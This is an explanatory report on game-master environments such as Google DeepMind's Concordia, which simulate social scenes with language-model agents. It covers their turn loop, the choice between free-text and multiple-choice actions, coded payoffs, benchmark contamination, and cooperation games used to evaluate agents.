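# Game-master environments for testing the social behaviour of language-model agents

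## How a game master runs a simulated social scene

A game-master environment is a text simulation in which language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the characters. Each model writes what its character wants to do, and another part of the program, the game master, decides the result and keeps track of things like money, goods and votes. Researchers use these environments to model how human groups behave and to test how AI agents themselves behave, such as whether they keep a bargain, share a scarce resource or give way in a dispute. In December 2023 Google DeepMind released Concordia, a software library for building such scenes.

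The idea comes from tabletop role-playing games. In Dungeons & Dragons, most players speak for one hero each, while one player, the game master, is storyteller and referee. A player says what their hero tries to do, such as jump a ravine, and the game master uses the rulebook and dice to decide whether the hero succeeds. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, adopted the name and the division of labour for Concordia. They also adopted the use of written records to constrain the story, such as a tally of health points, where a hero who reaches zero dies. For the characters' memories, they borrowed a design from Generative Agents, a simulation that Park and colleagues published earlier the same year.

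Social scientists had run agent-based models for decades before Concordia, but mostly abstract ones in which simple agents follow coded rules. A programmer can specify the result of each of five possible moves, but not of every sentence an agent might produce. An environment that accepts free language therefore needs something that can read each sentence and apply common sense to it, which in Concordia is a language model.

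### The parts of a scene

In an invented example, Mara is at a village market with 12 coins. She wants a lantern that Tobias is selling at his stall for 20 coins.

Mara is a *player agent*, a language model with instructions and a memory that acts as one character. The same model may well play Tobias too. The *scaffold*, the code and prompts around the model, keeps the characters separate by giving each its own history and view of the scene. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, used Concordia to test whether a model can work out what another person believes, partly because of this separation. A model that reads a whole conversation at once has access to what every character knows, whereas Concordia calls the model separately for each character, with only that character's knowledge in the prompt.

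Mara also needs a past. In the 2023 design, the experimenter supplies a few biographical facts and personality traits. The model uses these to write a backstory, then turns the backstory into a series of formative memories at different ages. Vezhnevets and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the resulting agents show the traits.

An *observation* is text that the game master sends to a player about what that player's character can perceive. An *event statement* is the game master's sentence saying what happened after an attempted action. A *state variable* is a quantity that the environment tracks explicitly, such as Mara's 12 coins or the number of lanterns on the stall. Concordia calls these "grounded variables", and each experiment has its own set, such as money and goods for a small business, votes for a town election, or the remaining stock for a lobster fishery. In an exploratory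 study, *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) simulated house builders under different systems of government and added a single module that tracked every agent's inventory, skill, building, votes and taxes.

Vezhnevets and colleagues give the game master four duties. It keeps the state of the world consistent, tells players what they can observe, decides how their actions affect the world and each other, and settles conflicts between actions, as when two customers reach for the last lantern. They consider maintaining the state variables its most important job. The game master works out how an action changes them, records the change, checks that the result is valid, and tells the player if the action was invalid. Their example is an economic simulation in which the game master tracks everyone's money and "perhaps" stops agents from paying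 more than they have. The library leaves that rule to whoever builds the scene, and the builder of Mara's market has included it.

### One turn at the market

Vezhnevets and colleagues write the loop as four sampling equations that share the same notation. The letter *p* stands for the language model, treated as a probability distribution over texts, and ~ means that the program draws a text from that distribution. The dot stands for the text to be generated, the upright bar means "given", and the material in the prompt follows the bar. Each *f* is a formatting function that assembles a prompt from stored pieces. The subscript *t* counts time steps.

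The game master starts the turn by updating its record of the scene. It then tells Mara that she is at the market, that she has 12 coins, and that Tobias is selling a lantern for 20. It does not tell Tobias how many coins she has. Then it asks Mara to act.

Her scaffold now builds the context for the decision. It does this through *components*, modules that each maintain a short statement about one aspect of the character or her situation. One holds "Mara is at the market and it is getting dark", another "Mara is impatient and hates walking home without a light", a third "Mara means to buy the lantern before the stall closes". The selection follows an account of human choice by March and Olsen, who hold that people act as if they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The model reads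 the statements and the question, and produces an action:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)) \qquad (1)$$

Here *a* is the action, **z** is the set of statements in Mara's components, and *f*ᵃ is the function that turns them into a prompt, in the simplest case by stringing them together. Suppose the draw is "Mara hands Tobias 20 coins and takes the lantern." Another draw from the same prompt could have produced haggling, or a walk home in the dark, so a single run is weak evidence about an agent.

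The right-hand side omits Mara's long-term memory because a memory can affect what she does only by passing through a component. If Tobias cheated her last week and no component retrieves that fact, it won't affect this purchase. If she then seems forgiving in the transcript, the cause may be a gap in the scaffold rather than the model.

The statements themselves come from a second draw:

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)) \qquad (2)$$

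The superscript *i* identifies one component, and the left-hand side is that component's next statement. The letter **m** is the long-term memory, a set of sentences to which the program adds each observation as it arrives. The function *f* with superscript *i* produces the component's query, and it can use both the memory and the other components' current statements. A planning component, for instance, can revise its plan when an observation has made the old one pointless. Components can update at different rates, so a builder may refresh a character's general outlook less often than her plan for the evening.

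The query has to select only some memories, because a complete record of a life would not fit into the text a model can take in at once. Following Park and colleagues' design, a component retrieves the entries relevant to its question from an associative memory. The package description of *Concordia* therefore lists both a language model and a text embedder as requirements. A text embedder is a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

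Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that Equations 1 and 2 are nearly the same operation. In both, the model generates a sentence from some context. One of those sentences counts as an action only because the game master treats it as one.

So far Mara has only tried to buy the lantern. The game master now decides what happened:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t) \qquad (3)$$

The letter *e* is the event statement and *a* is Mara's attempt from equation 1. Here **z** means the game master's components instead of Mara's. They describe the whole scene: who is where, who holds what, that Mara has 12 coins and that the lantern costs 20. The function *f* with superscript *e* puts these into a prompt. The model reasons through some intermediate steps and then writes, "Mara counts out her coins, comes up eight short, and Tobias keeps the lantern." That sentence goes into the game master's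 memory and becomes part of the world's history.

The game master then updates the state variables. It updates its components by equation 2, as a player does, but for a quantity such as money, the builder can replace the draw with a few lines of Python. A special component holds the number, changes it after a relevant event, and reports it to the model as a sentence ("Mara has 12 coins"). In this case, Mara still has 12 coins and the lantern is still on the stall.

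In the 2023 code, the model writes the event statement before the main update of the state variables, so the two can conflict. If the model overlooked the price and wrote that Mara walked off with the lantern, the event statement would describe a sale that her balance in the ledger could not cover. A builder can add an earlier check. Components can respond to the attempted action before the model writes the event, so a component's code could compare Mara's balance of 12 with the price of 20 and give the model a refusal to narrate.

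Last, the game master tells the players what they could have noticed:

$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})) \qquad (4)$$

The letter **o** is the set of observations for player *i* (the superscript now indexes players, whereas in equation 2 it indexed components), **z** is the game master's set of statements after the event, and *f* with superscript *o* formats those statements. As printed, the right-hand side does not depend on which player receives the text. In the code, however, a component can return a different partial view for each player. Mara learns that she is eight coins short, Tobias learns that a customer wanted the lantern and could not pay, and a third villager, who is at the well behind the church, gets no observation.

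Any component may now end the episode. If none does, play passes to the next character in a random order, which Concordia also borrows from tabletop games, and the clock advances either after each player's turn or after all of them have acted. Builders can run the players' turns in parallel to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often causes inconsistencies. When Mara's turn comes again, the refusal is in her memory and her plan has changed. She might ask Tobias to give her the lantern now and accept the other eight coins on Friday. If he trusts her enough to agree, she will have to decide on Friday whether to pay him.

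That exchange would need several lines of dialogue, and a clock that moves an hour per turn is too coarse for it. In Concordia, a component of the main game master starts a second, nested game master whose clock moves in shorter steps. The second game master runs the conversation to its end and then passes its memories to the first.

### What the game master can ask for

A game master can ask other kinds of questions besides "What does Mara do next?" In the implementation that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe, every request for an action specifies the wording of the question and the type of answer, which can be free-form, categorical or a float. A free-form answer is any text, for example in reply to "What would Alice do in the next hour?" A categorical answer is a choice from a list, such as yes or no in reply to "Would Alice eat steak for dinner?" A float is a number that can include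 decimals.

The three types produce what this report calls a *free-text action*, a *multiple-choice action* and a numerical answer, and Mara's purchase is handled differently under each. With free text, something has to recognise her sentence as an attempt to buy, find the price and compare it with the coins she has. If the game master instead asks how many coins she offers and she answers 20, a single line of code can reject the bid if she has too few. If it gives her a list of actions, the builder can leave out "buy the lantern" whenever she has fewer than 20 coins. Then the refusal never happens, and neither does the request for credit that followed it, unless the builder included asking for credit on the list.

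A *mixed scenario* combines free-text talk or action with multiple-choice decisions. Mara and Tobias could haggle in their own words for ten minutes, and then the game master could ask each to accept or decline. Lombardi and Lenci built a different kind, in which one character says something like "Can you open the window?" in a room where the window handle is broken, and the listener picks one of four responses. Only the players are limited to a menu. A language-model game master then writes the event statement in open prose, and another component determines whether and how the chosen action affects the other character.

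### Model calls and ordinary code

The game master is a program that calls a language model only at the points its builder chooses. Some components can run without the model, such as one that tracks a character's hunger by counting the calories eaten, or one that simulates the fish in a lake with differential equations. Vezhnevets and colleagues require only that every component can express its state in language, so that the model can read it.

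*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum between letting the model invent anything and keeping it within hard-coded limits, with most environments mixing the two. Concordia's parts have become more interchangeable since its first release. In version 2.0, announced in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), game masters and players are the same kind of object, built from the same kinds of component.

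Other systems divide the work between model and code differently. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (2024), a language model runs and narrates a tabletop game. When a player attempts something difficult, the model calls a coded function that generates random numbers and determines success or failure by the rules of the game. Other functions change the state variables directly. In the market example, the model would recognise Mara's sentence as a purchase and call a payment function. The function would return a failure because Mara has 12 coins and needs 20, and the model would then describe Tobias shaking his head. This would prevent arithmetic errors in the payment, but the model could still fail to recognise a purchase, or describe a successful sale after the function has returned a failure.

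### Where builders differ

The loop leaves three choices open.

The builder of a simulated market must choose how to decide outcomes. The builder can let a language model judge every attempt, or write a *payoff rule*, a formula that turns the agents' decisions into changes in money or score, and use the model only for narration. A model can rule on offers that nobody foresaw, such as a promise to pay on Friday or the loan of a lantern in exchange for a day's work. A formula always gives the same result for the same decisions, and a reader can check it.

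The builder also decides whether agents give their decisions to the game master in their own words, as a pick from a list, or as talk followed by a pick. This is partly for convenience, since code can process "accept" far more easily than a paragraph of hints. But the agent also learns from a list what the builder considers possible, and an agent that would never have thought of cheating Tobias may find "take the lantern and run" among its options.

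The experimenter still has to choose what to score, because none of the four equations contains a reward. Concordia tracks Mara's coins to keep the story consistent, and the experimenter decides separately whether to make them a *scored state variable*, whose value or change in value serves as the agent's score. Vezhnevets and colleagues, who had social science mainly in mind, suggested outcomes such as questionnaire answers, the volume of trade or the average price. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) covers a contest held on Concordia at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference to compare agents, which requires a score for each agent. Money is the obvious candidate, because the environment already counts it. But Mara, who ends her turn with 12 coins, would also have 12 if she had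 tried to steal the lantern and failed, or if she had given up on it and helped Tobias pack up his stall, so a score based on coins would treat all three cases the same. The alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and rates the agent's conduct.

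## Free-text actions and open outcomes: the case for leaving them open

Concordia's creators have made the fullest case for letting agents do anything they can describe, and they base it on a view of how people decide. March and Olsen, whose three questions Concordia's components follow, distinguish two ways of justifying a decision. Under a *logic of consequence*, a person compares the likely results of the options and picks the best. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, a person answers the three questions and does what someone like them would do in such a situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI research had mostly assumed the logic of consequence. Concordia agents follow the logic of appropriateness. They have "no utility function under the hood", and an agent takes an action because the model predicts that such a character would act in a similar way.

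*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a general account of human conduct that treats a decision as the completion of a pattern. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. A language model that continues this text will probably have her eat the apple. If her memory also includes her friend Bob asking her to save the apple for him, the model will probably have her eat the banana. A belief that apples are forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also change what she does in every later scene with an apple.

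The three questions become a chain of model calls, each with the earlier answers in its prompt:

$$z^{(k)}_t \sim p(\cdot \mid \phi_k(o_t, z^{(1)}_t, \ldots, z^{(k-1)}_t)) \qquad (5)$$

Here *o* is the latest observation, *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer to question *k*, and *φ*ₖ is the function that puts question *k* to the model, as *f* did in equations 1 to 4. The first answer describes the situation, the second describes the person, and the last draw is the action. An early answer affects everything after it. Mara will probably haggle if her model classes the scene at the stall as haggling, but she may offer to help Tobias if it classes him as a friend in difficulty.

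### What a menu leaves out

Leibo and colleagues take one of their examples from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, stays with her college friend Kim. Looking for something to read in bed, she passes over a shelf of Kim's diaries without a thought and picks some dull short stories. In the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's refrigerator without asking. Nobody has told her that she may eat the food but not read the diaries. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where she also has an old friend, she would have hesitated even to phone, because she doesn't know what an unexpected call would mean there.

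Suppose a researcher turns Martha's evening into a multiple-choice question: read the short stories, read Kim's diary, or go to sleep. Martha was not considering the diary in the original story. If she now turns it down, the researcher will record that she resisted a temptation, but the list introduced that temptation. By writing the list, the researcher has also answered the first of the three questions for her, having already decided that the scene is about privacy.

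Multiple choice is still compatible with the theory, because an agent can ask what a person like Martha does here and pick the answer from a list. The researcher only loses the chance to see which actions the agent would think of itself and how it understands the scene before it sees any options.

Payoffs raise a similar problem. Vezhnevets and colleagues call game theory "a deeply opinionated modeling language" because the modeller must know, or assume, how everyone's actions combine to produce incentives. Often the modeller doesn't know. If Mara sweeps Tobias's stall in return for a discount, for example, it is hard to say what the deal will be worth to each of them next week. A Concordia scene can start without those values because its loop doesn't require a reward.

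This does not show that language models behave like Martha. Leibo and colleagues say they judge a theory by its usefulness and do not claim to describe how humans "really are". In the 2023 paper, the claim that models can answer the three questions realistically is a hypothesis, based on how much human culture their training text contains. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that a model may give a researcher a stereotype of a group instead of its members' experience. Whether the agents match real people needs separate evidence, which a later section discusses.

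### The contamination argument

Training on human culture causes problems when researchers reuse a famous experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

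Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that simply asking a language model to play this game is not a valid test, because models have "read" countless papers about it. A model that cooperates may be repeating what people write about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which case we would learn little about how it treats a partner. They report that many researchers think the experiment can still work if the experimenter hides the game by replacing the prisoners with another story that has the same incentives. In one such story, from *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026), two hospital managers simultaneously decide whether to transfer a batch of emergency supplies to the other hospital or keep it, with exactly the payoffs above.

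Vezhnevets and colleagues did not present the disguise as a solution. They listed contamination among the problems that nobody yet knew how to resolve.

### Whether a new story is enough

A model may recognise a familiar game even when it is disguised. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) examined an experiment in which pairs of models gained 100 points for choosing the same symbol and lost 50 for choosing different ones, until a population settled on one symbol. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Fewer correctly predicted how the population would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that disguising such a game with unusual symbols is unlikely to stop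 models from recognising it.

Their prompt hardly disguised the game, though, since it still had a "Player 1", a "Player 2" and a rule for payoffs in points. A full story can hide more, at least for simple games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports a test with tic-tac-toe under several disguises. Models often named the game when the researchers changed only the markers, or replaced the board with numbers that have to sum to 15. Models recognised it much less often when the number version became a story. The quality of play stayed mostly the same, with exceptions for some models. But tic-tac-toe has correct moves and doesn't involve social norms, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would keep a bargain that it didn't recognise as a textbook case.

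A model may also recognise a game without using what it knows about it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their original experiment on this ground in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. In their populations, a small committed minority could overturn an established convention, whereas agents that followed the textbook advice to repeat a successful choice should have kept the old one. They were less confident about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In informal trials in early 2024, most models said that they had based their choices on the existing literature.

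*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that memory is the whole explanation. Models from different companies were presumably trained on the same literature on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, yet they play it in very different styles. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies also train their models differently, and the same papers could lead to different habits.

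The theory of appropriateness poses the larger difficulty for the disguise. If agents act on what kind of situation they think they are in, a new story puts them in a new situation even if the payoffs are identical. The hospital experiment tests this with two versions of its story. In one, both hospitals belong to a shared regional arrangement for keeping up supplies, and in the other each hospital has its own. The researchers predicted more transfers in the regional version. If they are right, a high transfer rate may reflect what the model has learned about hospital managers with shared duties rather than a general tendency to cooperate.

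Models seem to differ in how much the story around a game affects them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which Lorè and Heydari found GPT-3.5 highly sensitive to whether a game involved diplomats or casual friends, while LLaMa-2 and GPT-4 did better at reasoning about the game's structure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast repeated games as the financial decisions of a chief executive, and its qualitative findings about how models infer an opponent's strategy did not change. An unchanged result is hard to interpret because the model may be reasoning from the payoffs in both versions or recognising the same game twice.

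Changing the payoffs is a more informative test. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer textbook games perfectly but do much worse on newly generated ones, as would be expected if they were recalling solutions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) applies the idea to social games. One version of each game has a new story and the old payoffs, and another changes the payoffs so that the result familiar from human experiments is no longer advantageous. In the altered ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points. A responder that follows the payoffs will refuse an offer of 37, while one that repeats the usual behaviour may well accept it. Because the models might never propose such an offer to each other, the researchers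 also present responders with fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, twenty games each.

A new story is worth using but isn't enough on its own. A careful experimenter would present the same dilemma in several stories, change the incentives in some of them, and afterwards ask the model what the scene resembled.

### Entities, components and engines

Telling one dilemma through several stories is much easier if the builder can change the setting without rebuilding the characters. The version of Concordia that Vezhnevets and colleagues described in 2025 supports this with a pattern from video-game programming. An *entity* is little more than a name and a container for components, which provide everything it can do. Mara, Tobias and the game master are all entities. A company with a component for its accounts could also be an entity, as could a court with a component for its proceedings. To make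 Tobias forgetful, the builder swaps only his memory component. The library also includes *prefabs*, which are ready-made collections of components that a builder can copy and adjust.

An *engine* runs the loop by making two main calls on each entity, "observe" and "act". When Mara observes that Tobias wants 20 coins, the engine lets each of her components process the news. The act call has more steps:

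1. The engine passes on a request for action, usually from the game master, such as "What does Mara do next?"
2. Mara's *context components* respond. One might retrieve last week's quarrel from memory, another might ask the model what kind of person Mara is, and a third might report her 12 coins.
3. Her single *acting component* gathers these texts and returns one action.
4. All the components then get a chance to react to that action, for instance by updating a plan.

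Each entity has exactly one acting component because Concordia assumes one action per entity per step. This restricts little, since a step can last a second or a month. It also helps with experiments, because a researcher can keep Mara's memories and goals and replace only the acting component. The researcher can then compare an agent that bases its actions on what a person like Mara would do with one that tries to end the day with the most coins. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, the researcher can change its planning component and see whether the failure goes away.

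Concordia has several engines, and the choice between them can change the social problem. The simultaneous engine has everyone act in the same time step, as when traders submit their orders together. The sequential engine gives players turns, in a fixed order or one that the game master decides as the scene goes on. The asynchronous engine lets entities act at any time, like users of a social network. The hospital story needs simultaneous choices, because the dilemma would change if one manager saw the other's decision before choosing.

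### Three purposes

Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the people who use these scenes into three kinds by their goals, adapting a classification that the game designer Ron Edwards proposed for tabletop role-playing games. An *Evaluationist* wants to find out which AI system performs better, and needs standard scenarios, measurable success and a fair contest. A *Dramatist* wants a good story with rich characters. A *Simulationist* wants to study a real social process in a small model world where causes have realistic effects. Any of the three may also want to use the transcripts as training data for other models.

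Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that one library can serve Dramatists, Simulationists and Evaluationists, just as one game engine can support a shooter or a puzzle game. They concede that one scenario cannot serve all three equally well. Suppose Mara is eight coins short of the price of Tobias's lantern and tells him that her grandmother is ill and needs the light. A Dramatist's game master might have Tobias hand over the lantern because that makes a better story. A Simulationist would want the most plausible outcome for a stallholder who has rent to pay. An Evaluationist cares most that every agent who tries the same plea gets the same ruling.

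The case for open outcomes is therefore strongest for drama and simulation, where an unexpected action can be the most valuable part of a run. In evaluation, the tester may have nothing to compare such an action to. The group that argues for openness also helped run the NeurIPS contest, which the 2025 paper presents as an Evaluationist project.

### Stand-ins for absent players

*Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* (Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, 2025) uses Concordia to play the game that inspired it. The researchers wanted agents that could replace a human player who misses a session. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a version of Concordia from before the redesign. Three agents, each with a character sheet and components for the three questions, described their actions in free text, and a game master decided what happened. In one scenario a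 brewer asks the party to clear rats out of his cellar, and in the other a magical walrus asks them to find its missing otter child.

The researchers ran four experiments of ten runs, each run limited to 30 minutes. They read the transcripts and labelled actions by hand for whether they advanced the task, involved characters working together, and fitted the story. During the first two experiments, they also edited the prompts to stop agents from talking about real places or modern technology, to keep the characters in one location, and to prevent the simulation from inventing extra characters.

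The edits seemed to help a good deal. The interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the values) for actions that fitted the story was higher under the edited prompts than under a single opening prompt, rising from 3.1 to 6.1 for the first agent, from 1.5 to 4.4 for the second and from 0.25 to 7.4 for the third. Collaborative actions also rose for all three. The gains were less stable when the researchers stopped editing and repeated the final version ten times. The first agent's story-breaking actions then rose to 3, compared with 2.25 under the original prompt, and its actions that failed to advance the task rose to 4.5, compared with 3.

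The cause of the improvement is unclear. While rewriting the prompts, Joshi and colleagues also replaced the agents' separate goals with a shared goal and an instruction to collaborate, which they name as a possible explanation. The game master had also received "facts" that described what the players would do: in the brewery, they spend only a short time planning before heading for the basement, and in the search for the otter, they avoid combat by stealth. A game master with those instructions can move a party along regardless of what the agents contribute. That may be fine for a game night, where the aim is to keep the story going, but it makes the results poor evidence that the agents themselves had become more cooperative.

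### What open scenes make harder

Joshi and colleagues left the actions free, then used the prompts to narrow what the agents were likely to do. Leibo and colleagues explain why some narrowing is hard to avoid. An agent can write any sentence, but the environment will treat many sentences as invalid, often because of facts the agent may not be able to see. They suggest that the environment explain the rules at the start, return an error after an impossible action, or ask a leading question such as "do you want to throw something at Alice?" The leading question suggests an action to the agent, much as a menu would.

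Comparing agents is harder too. Suppose two agents start at the same stall with the same 12 coins, and one asks for credit while the other offers to sweep the floor. After a single turn they are in different scenes, and the game master has ruled on different requests. A gap between their final balances reflects their conduct, the opportunities that came up by chance, and the game master's rulings, which can be mistaken. Averaging over many runs removes some of the luck. Vezhnevets and colleagues also advise researchers to vary the details and wording of a scene, because models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias in how the game master treats one kind of request.

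According to the 2025 paper, evaluation needs balanced starting conditions, consistent protocols and reproducible outcomes. A builder can provide these only by fixing part of the scene in advance. The best check on contamination also requires this, because the builder has to specify the payoffs and then change them to see whether an agent is following the incentives or a remembered script.

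## Multiple-choice decisions and coded payoffs: the case for control

A builder can make the decisions that affect the score multiple-choice and leave the conversation around them open. When code computes the payoffs in such a mixed scenario, what the agents say affects the score only if it changes which option someone picks.

Multiple-choice decisions and coded payoffs let a tester count decisions without interpreting them, and compare runs even when the conversations went quite differently. The tester can also calculate the best result the agents could have reached, which is hard when agents may propose anything.

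### A haggling episode in numbers

Haggling over fruit is one of the five scenarios in the NeurIPS contest. A small version with invented numbers shows how a coded payoff works.

Tobias now sells apples. Once he has a buyer, he can fetch a crate from the orchard for 2 coins, and Mara can resell a crate in the next village for 5. Each starts with 10 coins. Mara doesn't know his cost, and he doesn't know her resale price.

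1. They talk in free text. Mara complains about bruises and Tobias mentions another customer. No coins change hands, whatever they say.
2. The game master asks Mara to pick an offer of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 coins, or to make no offer. She picks 3.
3. The game master asks Tobias to accept or refuse. He accepts.
4. Code updates both purses. Tobias receives 3 coins and pays the orchard 2, so he has 11. Mara pays 3 and resells the crate for 5, so she has 12.
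5. A language model may describe the handshake, but its description has no effect on the purses.

The payoff rule behind step 4 is short:

$$u_S = a(p - c), \qquad u_B = a(v - p), \qquad u_S + u_B = a(v - c) \qquad (6)$$

Here *u* with subscript *S* is the seller's gain and *u* with subscript *B* is the buyer's. The price is *p*, the seller's cost is *c* = 2 and the buyer's resale value is *v* = 5. The letter *a* is 1 if the seller accepts and 0 otherwise. The price cancels when the two gains are added, so it only determines how the total is split between seller and buyer.

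| Outcome | Tobias gains | Mara gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sale at 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sale at 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sale at 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sale at 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sale at any price from 2 to 5 produces a joint gain of 3 and leaves neither of them worse off than they would be without a sale. A sale at 1 produces the same joint gain, but Tobias loses a coin, so he has good reason to refuse.

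Suppose two agents each play Mara in 100 episodes against the same seller. The first closes 90 deals at an average price of 3. The second pushes harder and closes only 70, at an average price of 2.2. The first earns 180 coins and the second earns 196, but the first agent's deals create 270 of the 300 coins of joint gain available, while the second's create 210. A tester who cares about the buyer's own earnings will prefer the second agent, and one who cares about joint gain will prefer the first. The coded payoffs don't determine which tester is right, but anyone can compute both figures from the same records.

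With free-text decisions, someone would first have to read 200 conversations and decide whether "three, then, but you're robbing me" was an acceptance.

A haggling transcript from the contest shows why it is useful to store a seller's cost in the code. A seller called Maeve Parsnipvale says she paid two coins apiece for some bruised apples and offers to sell them for one and a half. The buyer holds out for one coin, and Maeve suggests one and a quarter. If she did pay two, she would lose three quarters of a coin on each apple at that price. The language-model summary that Smith and colleagues print alongside the quotations praises her flexibility and calls the result "a pragmatic agreement". A reader can't tell from the dialogue alone whether Maeve was bluffing about her cost or selling at a loss, but if her cost were in the code, subtracting it from the price would give the answer.

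### Schelling's binary choices

Haggling between two people is easy to tabulate, but ten agents with five options each can produce nearly ten million combinations of decisions. To keep their scenarios manageable, the contest's designers drew on a simplification from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*.

Schelling considered situations in which everyone has two options, and each person's result depends on their own choice and on how many others choose each option. A hockey player, for example, can wear a helmet or go without. He may want everyone to wear one but still leave his own off as long as his opponents do, to avoid a disadvantage. Only the number of others wearing helmets matters, not which ones, so with ten players there are eleven possible totals to consider, from nobody to everybody.

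Two games from Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, have exactly this form. In the Public Goods Game, each player either contributes one unit to a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor *k* and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who gave nothing. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a disaster will happen unless at least *m* players contribute. If enough do, everyone receives a benefit *k*. The payoffs to player *i* are:

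$$\pi_i = \frac{k\,n_c}{n} + \mathbf{1}_{D} \quad \text{(public goods)} \qquad (7)$$

$$\pi_i = k \cdot \mathbf{1}_{n_c \ge m} + \mathbf{1}_{D} \quad \text{(collective risk)} \qquad (8)$$

There are *n* players, of whom *n* with subscript *c* contribute. The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 when it doesn't, and *D* means that player *i* keeps the unit. Willis and colleagues set *k* to 2 in both games and *m* to half the group. With four players, each game comes down to eight numbers:

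| How many of the other three contribute | Public goods: contribute | Public goods: keep | Collective risk: contribute | Collective risk: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

In the Public Goods Game, keeping the unit always pays half a unit more than contributing it, although all four players get 2 if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, contributing pays better when exactly one other player contributes, because the second contribution prevents the disaster. Talk can therefore change what is in a player's interest. If Mara convinces Tobias that she will contribute and that the other two won't, he does better by contributing too.

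A table like this also shows the best and worst outcomes, which are not always obvious. In the Public Goods Game, the group's total is highest when all four players contribute, at 8 units. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, it is highest when exactly two do, at 10 units. If all four contribute, the total falls to 8, because two players have each given up a unit unnecessarily. The worst case is a single contributor, who gives up a unit to no effect and leaves the group with 3 units, one fewer than if nobody had contributed.

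Smith and colleagues apply Schelling's idea by dividing the players' possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They then score the agent under test by the proportion of agents in the group that play jointly cooperative strategies. One advantage of counting cooperators is that it doesn't require comparing different people's welfare. Adding up coins does, because it treats a coin as equally valuable to a rich merchant and a poor one, and economists and philosophers have long disputed such comparisons. However, counting cooperators works only if the designer already knows what cooperation looks like in the scenario.

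That condition matters in the Collective Risk Dilemma above, where a plain count of contributors would rank the group of four above the group of two, even though the group of two ends up with more. The designer would have to define joint cooperation as "exactly enough people contribute" for the count to match the total.

### The rules of the five scenarios

The contest's five substrates are Reality Show, Pub Coordination, Haggling, Labor Collective Action and State Formation. Smith and colleagues describe the rules in prose, including what the agents talk about and what they eventually have to decide. They don't give payoff formulas or list which decisions agents make from a menu.

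Reality Show has the clearest division between talk and decision. Contestants play a series of small games, each alternating between a communication phase, in which they discuss strategy, and an action phase, in which they commit to a decision. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both get the worst result if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each contestant's moves and points are the natural things to track.

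The promise "I'll cooperate" should affect the other player's choice differently in each of the three games. In the Stag Hunt, believing the promise gives a player good reason to cooperate too. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting even if it believes the promise. In Chicken, a player who believes the other will give way earns more by pressing on. An agent that responds to a friendly message the same way in all three games hasn't understood the incentives.

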